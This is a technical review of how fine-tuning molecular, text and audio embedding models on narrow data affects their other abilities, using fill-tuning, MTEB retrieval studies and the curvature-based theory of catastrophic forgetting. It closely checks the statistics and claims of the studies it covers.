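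### ClinTox and its 112 toxic molecules

Without ClinTox, the mean changes for the random, BACE-only and combined sets are all between 0 and −0.2%, and the sequential mean becomes a gain. Nearly all the evidence for damage therefore depends on how reliable ClinTox is.

The dataset is small and imbalanced. *CombiMOTS* (2026), a paper on generating new drug molecules, counts 1,366 non-toxic and 112 toxic molecules, so just under 8% are positive. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) attributes the imbalance to the source of the data, because by the clinical trial stage approved compounds greatly outnumber those that fail for toxicity.

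The number of toxic molecules in the test set matters most for the AUC. If the test set is a tenth of the data, a common choice, it has about 11 toxic molecules and 137 non-toxic ones. Each toxic molecule then accounts for one eleventh of the score, so moving a single one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.09. The combined set lowered it by 0.081 and the BACE set by 0.041. If the test set is a fifth of the data, moving one toxic molecule this way would lower the AUC by about 0.045, and moving two would lower it by more than the largest drop in the table.

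The usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives about 0.07 for a score of 0.88 on 11 positives and 137 negatives, and about 0.05 with twice as many of each. These figures overstate the uncertainty when comparing two versions of one model, because both are tested on the same molecules and will tend to do badly on the same ones. Even so, a drop of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, and a drop of 0.08 is suggestive at most.

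All five additions lowered the ClinTox score, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all five are compared with the same original score of 0.8805. If that score was high by chance, every later version would look worse. There is some reason to suspect this, because the medium-sized SELFIES-TED model, with about 160 times as many weights, scored only 0.8586 on the same task before any further training.

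The labels are also rough. *MoleculeNet* built the toxic class from drugs in clinical trials that had been terminated, suspended or withdrawn for a stated reason that included the word "adverse", "toxic" or "death". *Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Auxiliary Learning and Task-Specific Adaptation* (2024) points out that such outcomes also depend on patients' genetics and how a trial assesses its results, which makes methods hard to compare on ClinTox. The dataset has a second label for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, but Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Modality Representation Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, found that 98.8% of entries are either approved and non-toxic or unapproved and toxic. Averaging over the two labels would therefore add almost no independent evidence.

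The damage could still be real. A change to the embedding that blurred the features of a few unusual drugs would show up in this kind of test, and a chemist concerned with toxicity would want to know about it. But a few molecules changing places could produce the same numbers.

### How fill-tuning chooses its molecules

Wilson and colleagues reason that a small step in a good embedding should lead to a similar molecule. Where it leads to a very different one, the embedding is poorly organised, and a classifier that relies on it will probably make more errors there. Fill-tuning uses this idea to map the embedding, look for places where its quality changes, and decode new training molecules from them.

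The researchers first chose 5,000 points in the 128-dimensional space by Latin-hypercube sampling, a scheme that spreads the samples evenly along each coordinate. Around each point they took ten random steps of length 0.05 and decoded the results into SELFIES strings. They converted these into Morgan fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms that occur in a molecule, and compared each neighbour with the molecule at the central point by Tanimoto similarity:

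similarity(A, B) = features in both A and B / features in A or B

Two identical fingerprints score 1 and two with nothing in common score 0. The height of the surface at that point is the average score over the ten neighbours. The higher the average, the less small steps change the molecule.

Decoding and comparing molecules at every point would take too long, so the researchers fitted a smooth surface through the 5,000 heights and used that instead. Nearly all of this surface is interpolated, because dividing each of the 128 coordinates into only a low half and a high half gives 2¹²⁸ boxes, about 3 × 10³⁸, far more than 5,000 samples can cover.

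They then analysed the surface as physicists analyse the energy of a molecule, by its valleys and passes. A local minimum is the bottom of a valley, where neighbours are less alike than anywhere nearby. A transition state is a pass, which slopes down in one direction and up in all the others. Following the slope down from a pass on both sides leads to two minima, and joining these up produces a network in which each valley is a node and each pass links two of them. For every route from a minimum up to a pass, they computed a quantity called frustration:

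F = exp(−d² / 2l²) × (f_pass − f_min)

Here f_pass and f_min are the heights of the surface at the pass and at the minimum, d is the distance between the two, and l is a length scale, set to 80. The second factor is the rise in similarity along the route, and the first reduces F when the route is long. With heights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a distance of 5, F is almost exactly 0.4. At a distance of 80, it falls to 0.24.

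With l at 80, the first factor stays above 0.99 for any distance up to about 11, so over such distances the formula gives nearly the same weight to a gradual rise in similarity as to a steep one of the same size. The method is meant to find the regions where similarity varies most rapidly, but unless typical distances in this space run to tens of units, it mainly finds those where similarity varies most in total.

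An earlier study by the same group had averaged frustration over a whole dataset and found that it closely tracked the error of models trained on that dataset. For fill-tuning the researchers needed to know where the frustration is. They placed a bell-shaped bump on each route, three quarters of the way from the minimum to the pass, scaled it by F, and added up all the bumps:

roughness(x) = Σᵢ Fᵢ × N(x; x_min,i + ¾(x_pass,i − x_min,i), Σᵢ)

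N is a normal distribution. Its covariance Σᵢ has a variance of 0.99 along the route and 0.25 across it, which stretches the bump along the route. They searched this new surface for its 100 highest peaks and decoded a molecule from each.

The peaks lie closer to the passes than to the minima, so fill-tuning samples the areas near the worst parts of the embedding, where it still works but is beginning to fail. Wilson and colleagues sometimes describe the method, inaccurately, as sampling the worst parts themselves. They expect the sampled areas to lie inside the region covered by the training data or at its edges, where extra examples should most improve the predictions that users care about.

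### Why odd molecules might help

Few of the fill-tuning molecules had what Wilson and colleagues consider standard chemistry, and they did not resemble the molecules in the four tests. The researchers mapped the embedding with UMAP, a method that represents high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, using 10,000 molecules from PubChem to stand in for the pretraining data. Many of the new molecules fell into gaps between the PubChem molecules, and many others lay just outside the region the PubChem molecules covered.

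They suggest that learning from these examples also reorganises other parts of the embedding, much as reading nonsense words can help children sound out real ones. They also cite Skinnider (2024), who found that invalid SMILES strings can help a language model learn to write valid ones.

This seems to conflict with their explanation that random molecules hurt because they are probably far from the training data, since the molecules that helped are also mostly unlike the training data. Both could be true if distance hurts only beyond some point, or if the useful examples are those near the boundary. The map cannot settle this because it does not include the random molecules, and a two-dimensional map of a 128-dimensional space distorts distances.

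The random set is nevertheless the fairest control in the experiment. It had the same number of molecules as the fill-tuning set, decoded from the same embedding by the same decoder, so the two differ mainly in which points the researchers picked. Fill-tuning scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.018 on BACE, 0.007 on HIV, 0.004 on BBBP and 0.001 on ClinTox. This is the best evidence that the choice of points matters, but there was only one random set, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary from one random set to another.

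### Transfer to the larger models

Wilson and colleagues next trained two larger SELFIES-TED models further on the same 100 molecules, but did not map those models' own embeddings. Both models have 358 million weights. The medium model had been trained on 500 million molecules and the large one on 1 billion.

| Task | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.8540 → 0.8742 | 0.8628 → 0.8483 | 0.8505 → 0.8793 |
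| BBBP | 0.9057 → 0.9112 | 0.9095 → 0.9207 | 0.9117 → 0.9193 |
| ClinTox | 0.8805 → 0.8763 | 0.8586 → 0.8680 | 0.9243 → 0.9213 |
| HIV | 0.7589 → 0.7627 | 0.7892 → 0.7923 | 0.8086 → 0.8132 |
| Published mean change | +0.75% | +0.25% | +0.98% |

The figure for the large model is probably a little too low. The published table lists its BACE gain as 2.9%, but that is the difference in AUC points. The percentage change is 3.4%, which brings the mean gain to about 1.1%.

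The abstract claims an improvement of almost 1% "in all downstream tasks", which is true on average but not for every task. ClinTox scores fell in the small and large models, and the BACE score fell by 1.7% in the medium one. The other nine of the twelve scores rose. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more scores would rise about 7% of the time. That calculation assumes the results are independent, but they are not, because all three models were trained on the same molecules and evaluated on the same tests.

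BACE accounts for about three quarters of the total gain in both the small and the large model, just as ClinTox accounts for most of the damage in the other experiments. Its AUC rose by 0.020, fell by 0.015 and rose by 0.029 in the three models. Swings of that size suggest that the test is noisy. The HIV result is more convincing because that dataset is by far the largest and the score rose by 0.003 to 0.005 each time. But the gain is small, and sequential training on the task molecules raised the small model's HIV score by more than twice as much.

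Wilson and colleagues infer that all three models share weak regions that adding weights does not repair, and that the character of the data matters more than its quantity. The transfer is surprising if the gains are real, because the molecules came from one model's map and were used on others with a different embedding. However, they ran no random or task-specific sets on the larger models, so it is unclear whether these particular molecules were needed. Their results also show a benefit from quantity. Before fill-tuning, the large model had a mean AUC 0.019 higher than the medium model, which has the same number of weights but half the training data. Fill-tuning then added 0.0095.

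### How large a difference of 1% is

A gain or loss of 1% is hard to interpret on these benchmarks because many other choices move the scores by more. Priyadarsini and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.893 on BACE, 0.952 on BBBP, 0.969 on ClinTox and 0.830 on HIV for their 354-million-weight model. The large model in the fill-tuning paper is similar in size and was also trained on a billion molecules, but before fill-tuning it scored 0.02 to 0.045 lower on every task. On three of the four tasks, that gap is larger than any change from fill-tuning. The two models may be different versions, and Priyadarsini and colleagues also used an automated search for the best classifier settings and reported the best result.

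*MoleculeCLA* (2024) argues that classifier settings can matter more on these benchmarks than the method under test. A change of a few thousandths in an embedding's score could be due solely to XGBoost building a different set of trees. *MoleculeCLA* also lists invalid structures and conflicting labels among the flaws in the data, and *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls for clearly defined structures and standard training and test splits.

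Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*. They tested frozen embeddings from 24 neural networks, along with 4 traditional fingerprints, by training three kinds of classifier on each for 25 datasets, with identical tuning throughout. They split the data by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, which makes the test harder because the test molecules are less like the training ones. They used a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from the results of pairwise contests, to judge which differences were larger than expected by chance.

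Only one network, CheMeleon, rated better than the ECFP fingerprint, a simple count of small groups of atoms, and its advantage was unclear in further tests on other datasets. The comparison did not include SELFIES-TED, but it is still relevant because ECFP is closely related to the Morgan fingerprints that Wilson and colleagues used to decide where the embedding was poor. Fill-tuning may be moving the embedding towards a similarity measure that a chemist could use directly, with almost no computation. Wilson and colleagues did not test a fingerprint, so their results do not show whether the tuned embedding is better than one.

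They have not revised the paper since posting it in February 2025, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment or tried fill-tuning on another kind of model. Their software, TopSearch, is public and includes example scripts for this analysis. Training the small model on 100 molecules takes little compute, so a repeat could draw a few dozen random sets and a few dozen BACE sets. It could train on each set at several learning rates, with the same number of gradient steps every time. The spread among the random sets would show how large a change has to be to need an explanation beyond chance.

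## Narrow additions to text and audio embedding models

The molecular experiment did not settle whether narrow data harm a general embedding, because one small test accounted for nearly all of the loss. Text embedding models allow a more reliable check, since researchers can test them on dozens of datasets, many with thousands of examples. In three studies from 2026, training on a single collection lowered retrieval performance on other material by roughly 4% to 9%. Other narrow additions did almost no damage.

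### Contrastive training

A text embedding model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Its developers then train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. This second stage is contrastive training, in which the model learns to compute similar vectors for the two texts in a pair and dissimilar ones for texts that do not match. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the loss for a text q, its match p and a set of mismatched texts n₁, n₂ and so on:

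loss = −ln [ exp(s(q, p)) / (exp(s(q, p)) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, nⱼ))) ]

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose s is 0.8 for the match and 0.3 for a single mismatched text (a negative). The loss is then 0.47, and it rises to 0.64 if the negative scores 0.7. The gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's s equals that negative's share of the denominator, so the negatives most similar to q influence training most.

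A training program can use the other pairs in a batch as negatives without needing extra data. Most of these are unrelated to the query, so the model can reject them by topic alone and learns little from them. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which resemble a correct match but are wrong. In one synthetic example, the query is for documentaries about how microplastics affect human health, and the hard negative describes a documentary about plastic and marine life.

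### MTEB and the shared vector space

The usual test of general embedding quality is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The version in the synthetic-data study has 56 datasets: 15 for retrieval, 12 for classification, 11 for clustering, 10 for sentence similarity, 4 for reranking, 3 for classifying pairs of texts and 1 for summarisation. For classification, the benchmark trains a small linear classifier on the fixed embeddings, and for clustering it runs a standard clustering algorithm. For retrieval, reranking and sentence similarity, it compares the embeddings directly by cosine similarity.

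All these tasks therefore use the same distances. The squared distance between two vectors of unit length is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity, so training that makes two texts more similar for one purpose moves them closer together for every other. For example, a search for reviews of a film needs both an enthusiastic review and a scathing one near the query, but a program that groups reviews by opinion needs them far apart. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates also add up to 1, so the more of the vector encodes opinion, the less remains for subject matter. Classification should suffer least, because the classifier can learn which coordinates to use, while clustering and retrieval use the distances as they are.

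*Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) reports this kind of conflict between sentence similarity and retrieval. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each kind of data and merged the weight changes. The merged model did better on average, in both English and Chinese, than a model trained on both kinds of data together.

### Synthetic data for particular tasks

Developers often have a large language model write extra training pairs, hoping to cover more tasks. For the synthetic-data study, researchers generated about 500,000 examples with Llama 3.1 models and added them to about 1.5 million public ones. They sorted the examples by the lengths of the two texts. A long-short example might pair a data breach report with the label "high risk", which resembles classification. A short-long example pairs a brief query with a full document, as in retrieval.

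Adding synthetic data raised the average MTEB score of a model built on Mistral-7B from 65.4 to 66.9. To measure the effect of each category of synthetic data, the researchers trained 16 models on the public data plus every combination of four categories. A category's influence was the mean score of the eight models that included it minus the mean of the eight that did not. Long-short data raised classification by 6.65 points and clustering by 1.19. Short-long data raised reranking by 0.27 points but lowered sentence similarity by 1.34. Short-short data, which pair two brief texts, gave no significant gain on any type of task. Even where a category helped, most individual datasets did not change significantly. For example, long-short data clearly improved only 2 of the 11 clustering datasets.

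A missing gain is weak evidence that a category has no effect. The short-short category had only about 20,000 examples, or 1% of the full mixture, while the long-short category had 108,000. The eight models in each group also differed in their other data, and that noise could hide a small effect. But four categories and seven task types make 28 comparisons, and one or two of these would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The trade-offs are more credible because similar ones appeared with a second base model and with data from a smaller Llama model.

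These models learned from all their data at once, so they had no earlier embedding quality to lose. The experiment shows that tasks compete for the same embedding space, which is only part of forgetting.

### Fine-tuning on a single collection

Chen and Wu (2026), in *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, on SkillRet, a benchmark in which the model must find the right skill description for an AI agent among 6,660 candidates. They measured performance by nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top of the first ten. The score on SkillRet rose from 52.2 to 66.2, but the mean over 15 MTEB retrieval tasks fell from 49.9 to 45.4.

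After fine-tuning, Chen and Wu raised the general score by up to 8 points, past its original level, by adding a learned vector to each query's embedding without changing the weights again. The vector is trained on the judgements of a separate ranking model, so the gain does not prove that fine-tuning had only displaced the old knowledge rather than erased it. With ten judgements per query, the same technique raised the original model's score by 7.1 points.

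*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar loss in a model for product search. Standard contrastive fine-tuning lowered the model's mean nDCG@10 on six BEIR retrieval datasets from 44.6 to 41.6. Fine-tuning with a modified objective lowered it only to 44.3, so the product data alone do not explain the loss.

Such losses are easy to miss. In *RAGAL*, Mușetoiu (2026) describes an assistant that searches old support tickets and official documents for the technical-support staff of a Romanian government agency. He fine-tuned its embedding model, bge-m3, for one epoch on 4,835 pairs, each matching a user's description of a problem with the ticket that resolved it. The share of ticket searches with the right result in the top ten rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. The same figure for document searches fell from 88.1% to 84.9%, which he discovered only after building a separate test for documents.

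That test had 126 queries, so the score fell by four queries. The correct document also came first for eight fewer queries, so chance is a less likely explanation, though the two counts overlap. When Mușetoiu trained again with 1,962 added pairs of synthetic questions and document passages, the document score returned to 88.1% and the ticket score stayed at 85.0%. The test questions came from the same generator as the added pairs, so the 88.1% probably overstates how well the new model retrieves documents.

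### Words and emotions in an audio model

Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, found that adding more than 200,000 recordings of single words and read speech to a model's training corpus made it far better at recognising spoken keywords but worse at recognising emotion in a voice. The model places audio clips and written captions in one vector space, and it combines a frozen model for text and images with trainable parts that handle sound. It classifies a clip by comparing the clip's vector with those of the possible class names, without any training on the task.

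He then fine-tuned the resulting model for 2.6 epochs on one of two smaller collections. One was CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences with six emotions. The other contained clips he had selected from the existing training sources because their captions mentioned emotions or vocal sounds such as laughter.

| Stage | Clips | Keyword accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
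| Before the speech recordings | | 0.133 | 0.348 |
| After the speech recordings | | 0.894 | 0.211 |
| Then fine-tuned on acted sentences | 7,442 | 0.845 | 0.508 |
| Then fine-tuned on selected clips | 29,428 | 0.929 | 0.210 |

The selected clips did not improve how well the model recognized emotion, although there were four times as many of them as acted recordings and their captions named the emotion. Tonmoy attributes this to the negatives. If one caption describes a man yelling near ducks and another a child crying in the rain, the model can tell the clips apart by the ducks and the rain. Speakers in the acted recordings often say the same words, so the model has to use the tone of voice.

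To test this explanation, he kept the selected clips but replaced their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotion of the voice. Emotion accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.310, with a gain in all three training runs, while keyword accuracy fell from 0.930 to 0.903. The audio was the same, so the captions must have caused the difference. On improvised speech, emotion accuracy rose only from 0.204 to 0.223. CREMA-D probably helped so much partly because the main emotion test also uses actors and fixed sentences.

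The fine-tune on selected clips is also the best evidence that a narrow addition can be nearly harmless. Tonmoy tested it on nine tasks, including music genres, vehicle sounds and searching for audio by description. The worst change was a drop of 0.009, in music genre classification. But the clips were narrow without being off-distribution, since they came from sources the model had already trained on. The fine-tune also ran for only about 600 steps and left the base model frozen. Tonmoy did not report the nine-task test for the acted sentences, which were a more useful addition but changed the model much more, so it is unknown whether they harmed other tasks.

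### Similarity between the new data and the tests

Whether adding narrow data harms a model seems to depend on how closely the data resemble the tested tasks, how much the model changes during training, and whether the new objective matches the old one. Few experiments vary these factors one at a time.

In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) studied similarity using BERT, an older language model that learns by predicting masked tokens. Their seven specialised collections ranged from film reviews to medical abstracts and held between 56,000 and 100 million words each. On each collection, they trained one model from scratch and also continued training a general BERT that had learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They then trained small classifiers on the fixed embeddings for nine tasks, using only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples.

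When the collection matched the task, a model trained on it alone usually did about as well as the general one. On film reviews, the classifiers averaged 84.1% accuracy with embeddings from a model trained only on reviews, compared with 81.4% for general BERT. General BERT trained further on reviews reached 87.1%. The main exception was the smallest collection, 56,000 words of short questions, which was too small to train a good model from scratch.

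When the collection and the task came from different domains, continued training helped in some cases and hurt in others. The gains rose with the similarity between the collection and the task's text, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.96 depending on the measures. One similarity measure, the share of the task's word sequences that also occur in the training collection, partly reflects the collection's size, because a larger collection will contain more of these sequences whatever its subject. Yüksel and Kamps (2025), in *On Correlating Factors for Domain Adaptation Performance*, reached a compatible result for search models, which adapted better when the generated training queries came from a domain similar to the test documents.

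Added text on the same subject as the tasks is not always similar enough to them. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) continued the masked-token training of ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind as BERT, on three sorts of climate text: 1.28 billion tokens of mostly academic text, about 5 billion from the web and 0.14 billion of synthetic text. Training had two stages, the second with a falling learning rate. They then fine-tuned each version on nine climate tasks, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives the scores on one task, recognising climate commitments and actions, and the mean over all nine. The original ModernBERT scored 65.9 on commitments and 73.5 on average.

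| Added text | Commitments, stage 1 | Commitments, stage 2 | Mean, stage 1 | Mean, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 71.8 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Academic and synthetic | 67.9 | 66.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Academic and web | 65.9 | 68.8 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| All three | 67.1 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Adding the synthetic and web text to the academic text lowered the commitments score from 71.8 to 67.1 after the first stage. After the second stage, the model trained on all three kinds of text scored 6.4 points below the original on this task, though its mean over nine tasks was higher. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of the synthetic text alone with ten paired fine-tuning runs. The synthetic text lowered the commitments score by 3.9 points after the first stage but raised the score on a task about financial disclosure rules by 2.4. Both changes were statistically significant.

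Averaging the weights of three models, each trained on one of the sources, gave the best mean, 76.3, and a commitments score of 66.5. This agrees with the earlier result on merging models for similarity and retrieval. Yu and colleagues updated all the weights again for each task, so their scores measure how good a starting point each model is, not the quality of its fixed embedding. They also tested only climate tasks, so the experiment cannot show what the model lost on other subjects.

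### Strength of the update

Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, compared a strong and a gentle fine-tune on the same data. They trained a version of ModernBERT with 149 million weights to recognise when two questions mean the same thing, so that a program can reuse an earlier answer. The training data was 323,491 pairs of questions from Quora, and they then tested the model on 610 pairs of medical questions.

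After six epochs, precision, the share of predicted duplicates that were real duplicates, had risen by 22% on Quora and fallen by 8% on the medical questions. The gentler run used one epoch, a learning rate of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 16, and a cap of 0.5 on the gradient norm, the overall size of each gradient. Medical precision then rose by 4%, although the model had trained only on Quora pairs.

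These percentages seem to be percentage points, because Gill and colleagues call a rise from 78% to 87% a 9% gain. The gentle run raised Quora precision from 64% to 84%, so the other five epochs apparently added about two more points on Quora and lowered the result on medical text by twelve, a poor tradeoff for anyone who needs both. However, the runs differed in gradient cap as well as number of epochs, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

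The medical result is also imprecise. If the model labelled half of the 610 pairs as duplicates, the sampling error of its precision would be about 2.4 points. The gain of 4 points could then be due to chance, but the loss of 8 probably is not. Precision also depends on the similarity threshold for labelling a pair as duplicates, and fine-tuning can shift the similarities of all pairs. A gain on medical questions is still plausible, because the task was the same in both domains.

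Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model on a new task without a large loss elsewhere, as in the gentle run by Gill and colleagues. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) reports a similar result for embedding models fine-tuned to find the right passage among added distractors. The models improved greatly at that task, and their scores in each category of the full English MTEB changed only slightly.

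### Match of objective

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even at a task it was already trained on. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails*, Pande, Kumar and Damle (2025) used a small embedding model trained on over a billion sentence pairs, about 9.1 million of them from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages. They trained it further on up to a million MS MARCO examples and tested it on the same collection. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage and counts zero if none is in the top ten. The original model scored 0.303, and all four fine-tuned versions scored lower, from 0.205 to 0.262.

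Pande and colleagues conclude that the model was saturated, having already learned what MS MARCO could teach it. That would explain the absence of a gain, but not a loss of 13% to 32%. A change of objective is a likelier cause. The original training had compared each text with others in a batch of 1,024, whereas the fine-tuning used triplets of a query, a correct passage and one wrong passage:

loss = max(0, s(q, n) − s(q, p) + 0.2)

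This loss is zero once the correct passage scores 0.2 higher than the wrong one, however many other passages rank above it. The best fine-tuned version chose correctly in 97% of such comparisons, yet it searched the collection of 8.8 million passages worse than the original.

Pande and colleagues report final training losses of 2.26 and 3.10 for two versions, but their formula cannot give a loss above 2.2, so they probably used a different loss or scale from the one they describe. Those two versions had trained on hard negatives taken from the passages that the original model ranked 51st to 200th for each query. MS MARCO labels only a few correct passages per query, so some of these negatives may have been good but unlabelled answers. Pande and colleagues tested no other tasks, so their experiment shows that further training caused damage but not how it affected the model's general quality.

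Pavlova and Makhlouf (2025), in *MOSAIC*, tried to reconcile two objectives that often conflict. Masked-token training teaches a model new technical terms but can spoil the distances that contrastive training has established. Contrastive training preserves those distances but teaches new terms poorly, because each term is only one of many that the model averages into a single vector. Pavlova and Makhlouf added about 9,000 biomedical tokens to an existing embedding model's vocabulary and trained it on 20 million pairs of titles and abstracts with the combined loss

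L = 0.3 × L_masked + L_contrastive

The masked-token part of the loss covered only the new tokens, because it produces larger gradients and dominates training when applied to the whole vocabulary. A final stage used the contrastive loss alone.

They tested the middle stage on biomedical sentence similarity. The combined loss scored 88.1, against 84.4 for contrastive training alone and 64.0 when the masked-token loss covered the whole vocabulary at the same weight. When they ran the contrastive stage before the combined stage, the score fell to 70.5.

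MOSAIC's overall gain is small. On eight biomedical tasks from MTEB, the original model averaged 53.9, and plain contrastive training on the same biomedical text lowered this to 52.8. Pavlova and Makhlouf report an average of 54.6 for MOSAIC and describe it as an increase of 2.8%, but 54.6 is only 1.3% higher than 53.9. The eight MOSAIC scores in their table average 54.1, which would reduce the gain to 0.2 points.

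The damage was much larger when training started from a version of the model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Further biomedical training lowered its average on the same eight tasks from about 56 to 43.7, so the model became much worse even in the domain it was training on. As with the MS MARCO model, an embedding that was already well trained had more performance to lose. The peak learning rate of 0.0005, over seven times the rate in the Quora experiment, may have contributed.

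Pavlova and Makhlouf also tested MOSAIC on finding verses of the Qur'an that answer a question, after training on 7,587 pairs of related verses. It scored 36.8, against 33.6 for contrastive training alone. They present the method as preserving the original model's ability to tell texts apart, but they tested it only on biomedical and Qur'anic tasks, not on general ones.

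## Why training on narrow data changes other abilities

The usual explanation of forgetting rests on three premises. The loss on the new data contains no term for the old data. Old and new abilities depend on the same weights. Pretraining leaves the weights near a minimum of the old loss, so moving them in almost any direction raises that loss. Together, these premises imply that training on narrow data always damages a model's other abilities. In the text and audio experiments, however, the damage ranged from large to almost none, so some of the premises must hold only in part.

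### The cost of moving the weights

Suppose further training changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ. The old loss then rises by about

L_old(θ + Δ) − L_old(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss at θ, and g·Δ is the sum of slope times movement over all the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the old loss in every direction, or how quickly the slope changes. At a minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature term is left. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write that term as half the squared length of Δ times the curvature in the direction of Δ. Forgetting then depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction causes four times as much forgetting.

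A model with only two weights, x and y, illustrates this. Its loss on the old data is ½(10x² + 0.1y²), which is zero at (0, 0), where pretraining ended. Its loss on the new data is ½((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²), which is zero at (1, 1). The old loss curves a hundred times as sharply along x as along y, but the new loss is symmetric in x and y, so training on the new data moves both weights equally.

| Where training ends | x | y | Old loss | New loss |
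|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New loss only, to the end | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| New loss only, stopped early | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Old loss added at full weight | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Moving to (1, 1) raises the loss on the old data by 5.05, of which 5.00 comes from the change in x and 0.05 from the change in y. When the training objective includes the old loss, y moves most of the way and x hardly moves. Stopping the ordinary run early can keep the old loss just as low, but the model then learns much less of the new data. The added old loss is a retention term, meaning a part of the training objective that rewards keeping old behaviour. Here it shifts the movement towards y, the direction in which the old loss is nearly flat, which early stopping can't do.

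### Steep directions and flat ones

One of the two directions in this example is steep. In a real network steep directions are rare, so a random change to the weights may barely raise the loss. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained small networks on one task and then on another. Random weight changes as large as those from the second round of training barely raised the loss on the first task. The training itself raised that loss sharply, because nearly 10% of its movement was along the steepest 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% for a random change. So the premise that most movement raises the old loss is wrong, at least for these networks, but training doesn't move the weights at random.

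The new task's gradient can be concentrated in the few directions on which the old task relies. This happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so it does not seem to require similar tasks. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights left by the old task. Training tends to give each layer a few strong directions and many weak ones. Signals pass forwards through these layers and gradients pass backwards through them, which concentrates the new task's gradient in the same directions. They proved this for networks without nonlinear units, where the effect is absent with a single layer and grows stronger with more layers. It is unknown whether the effect is as strong in large language models.

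Pretraining may also not end near a minimum. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) compared the slope and curvature terms in small image networks shortly after they began a second task. Where forgetting was slow, the slope term made up 25% to 35% of the estimated damage if the network had learned the old task well, and 57% if it had only half learned it (78% accuracy on two-way choices). A language model that has read most of its pretraining text only once is probably not at a minimum either. The slope term can also be negative, in which case new training improves old performance, as the gentle fine-tune on Quora questions may have done for medical ones.

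The curvature formula is only approximate when the weights change a lot. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows that it becomes exact if H is replaced by the average curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new, with earlier points counting more. Watts and colleagues tested the ordinary version on 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. It usually overestimated the rise in the old loss. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and poor at high ones, and it was worse for models that had been pretrained longer. The formula is therefore better for explaining what drives forgetting than for predicting how much will occur.

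### Spare capacity

The strongest reason to doubt that learning must harm old abilities is that a model may have more weights than it needs. Störk gives the exact condition for the simple case of a fixed network with a trainable linear layer on top. Learning doesn't affect the old task if the update lies entirely in directions that the old data doesn't use. If both tasks use the same direction and need different values there, as with x in the example, some loss is unavoidable.

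Suppose the small model gains a third weight, z, that affects only the new data, so that the new loss becomes ½((x + z − 1)² + (y − 1)²). The weights x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1 now bring the new loss to zero and raise the old loss to only 0.05. But training on the new loss alone doesn't find this solution. It raises x and z together until each is ½, and the old loss reaches 1.3, about a quarter of the earlier damage. If the objective also includes the old loss at full weight, x stays at zero and training ends with an old loss of 0.04 and a new loss of 0.004. Spare capacity alone reduces forgetting, but nearly eliminating it also requires a retention term, which here is the old loss.

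Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found much the same in real training. They pretrained two language models of 6 million weights each on English, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty, which penalises changes in the model's predicted probabilities, applied to texts that the pretrained model had generated. The model pretrained on less data improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, by an amount that depended on the strength of the penalty.

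Marek and colleagues conclude that the heavily trained model was nearly full. They cite earlier estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for 6 million weights. They also pretrained a small model to convergence on various mixtures of English and Spanish, and none gave it a low loss on both languages.

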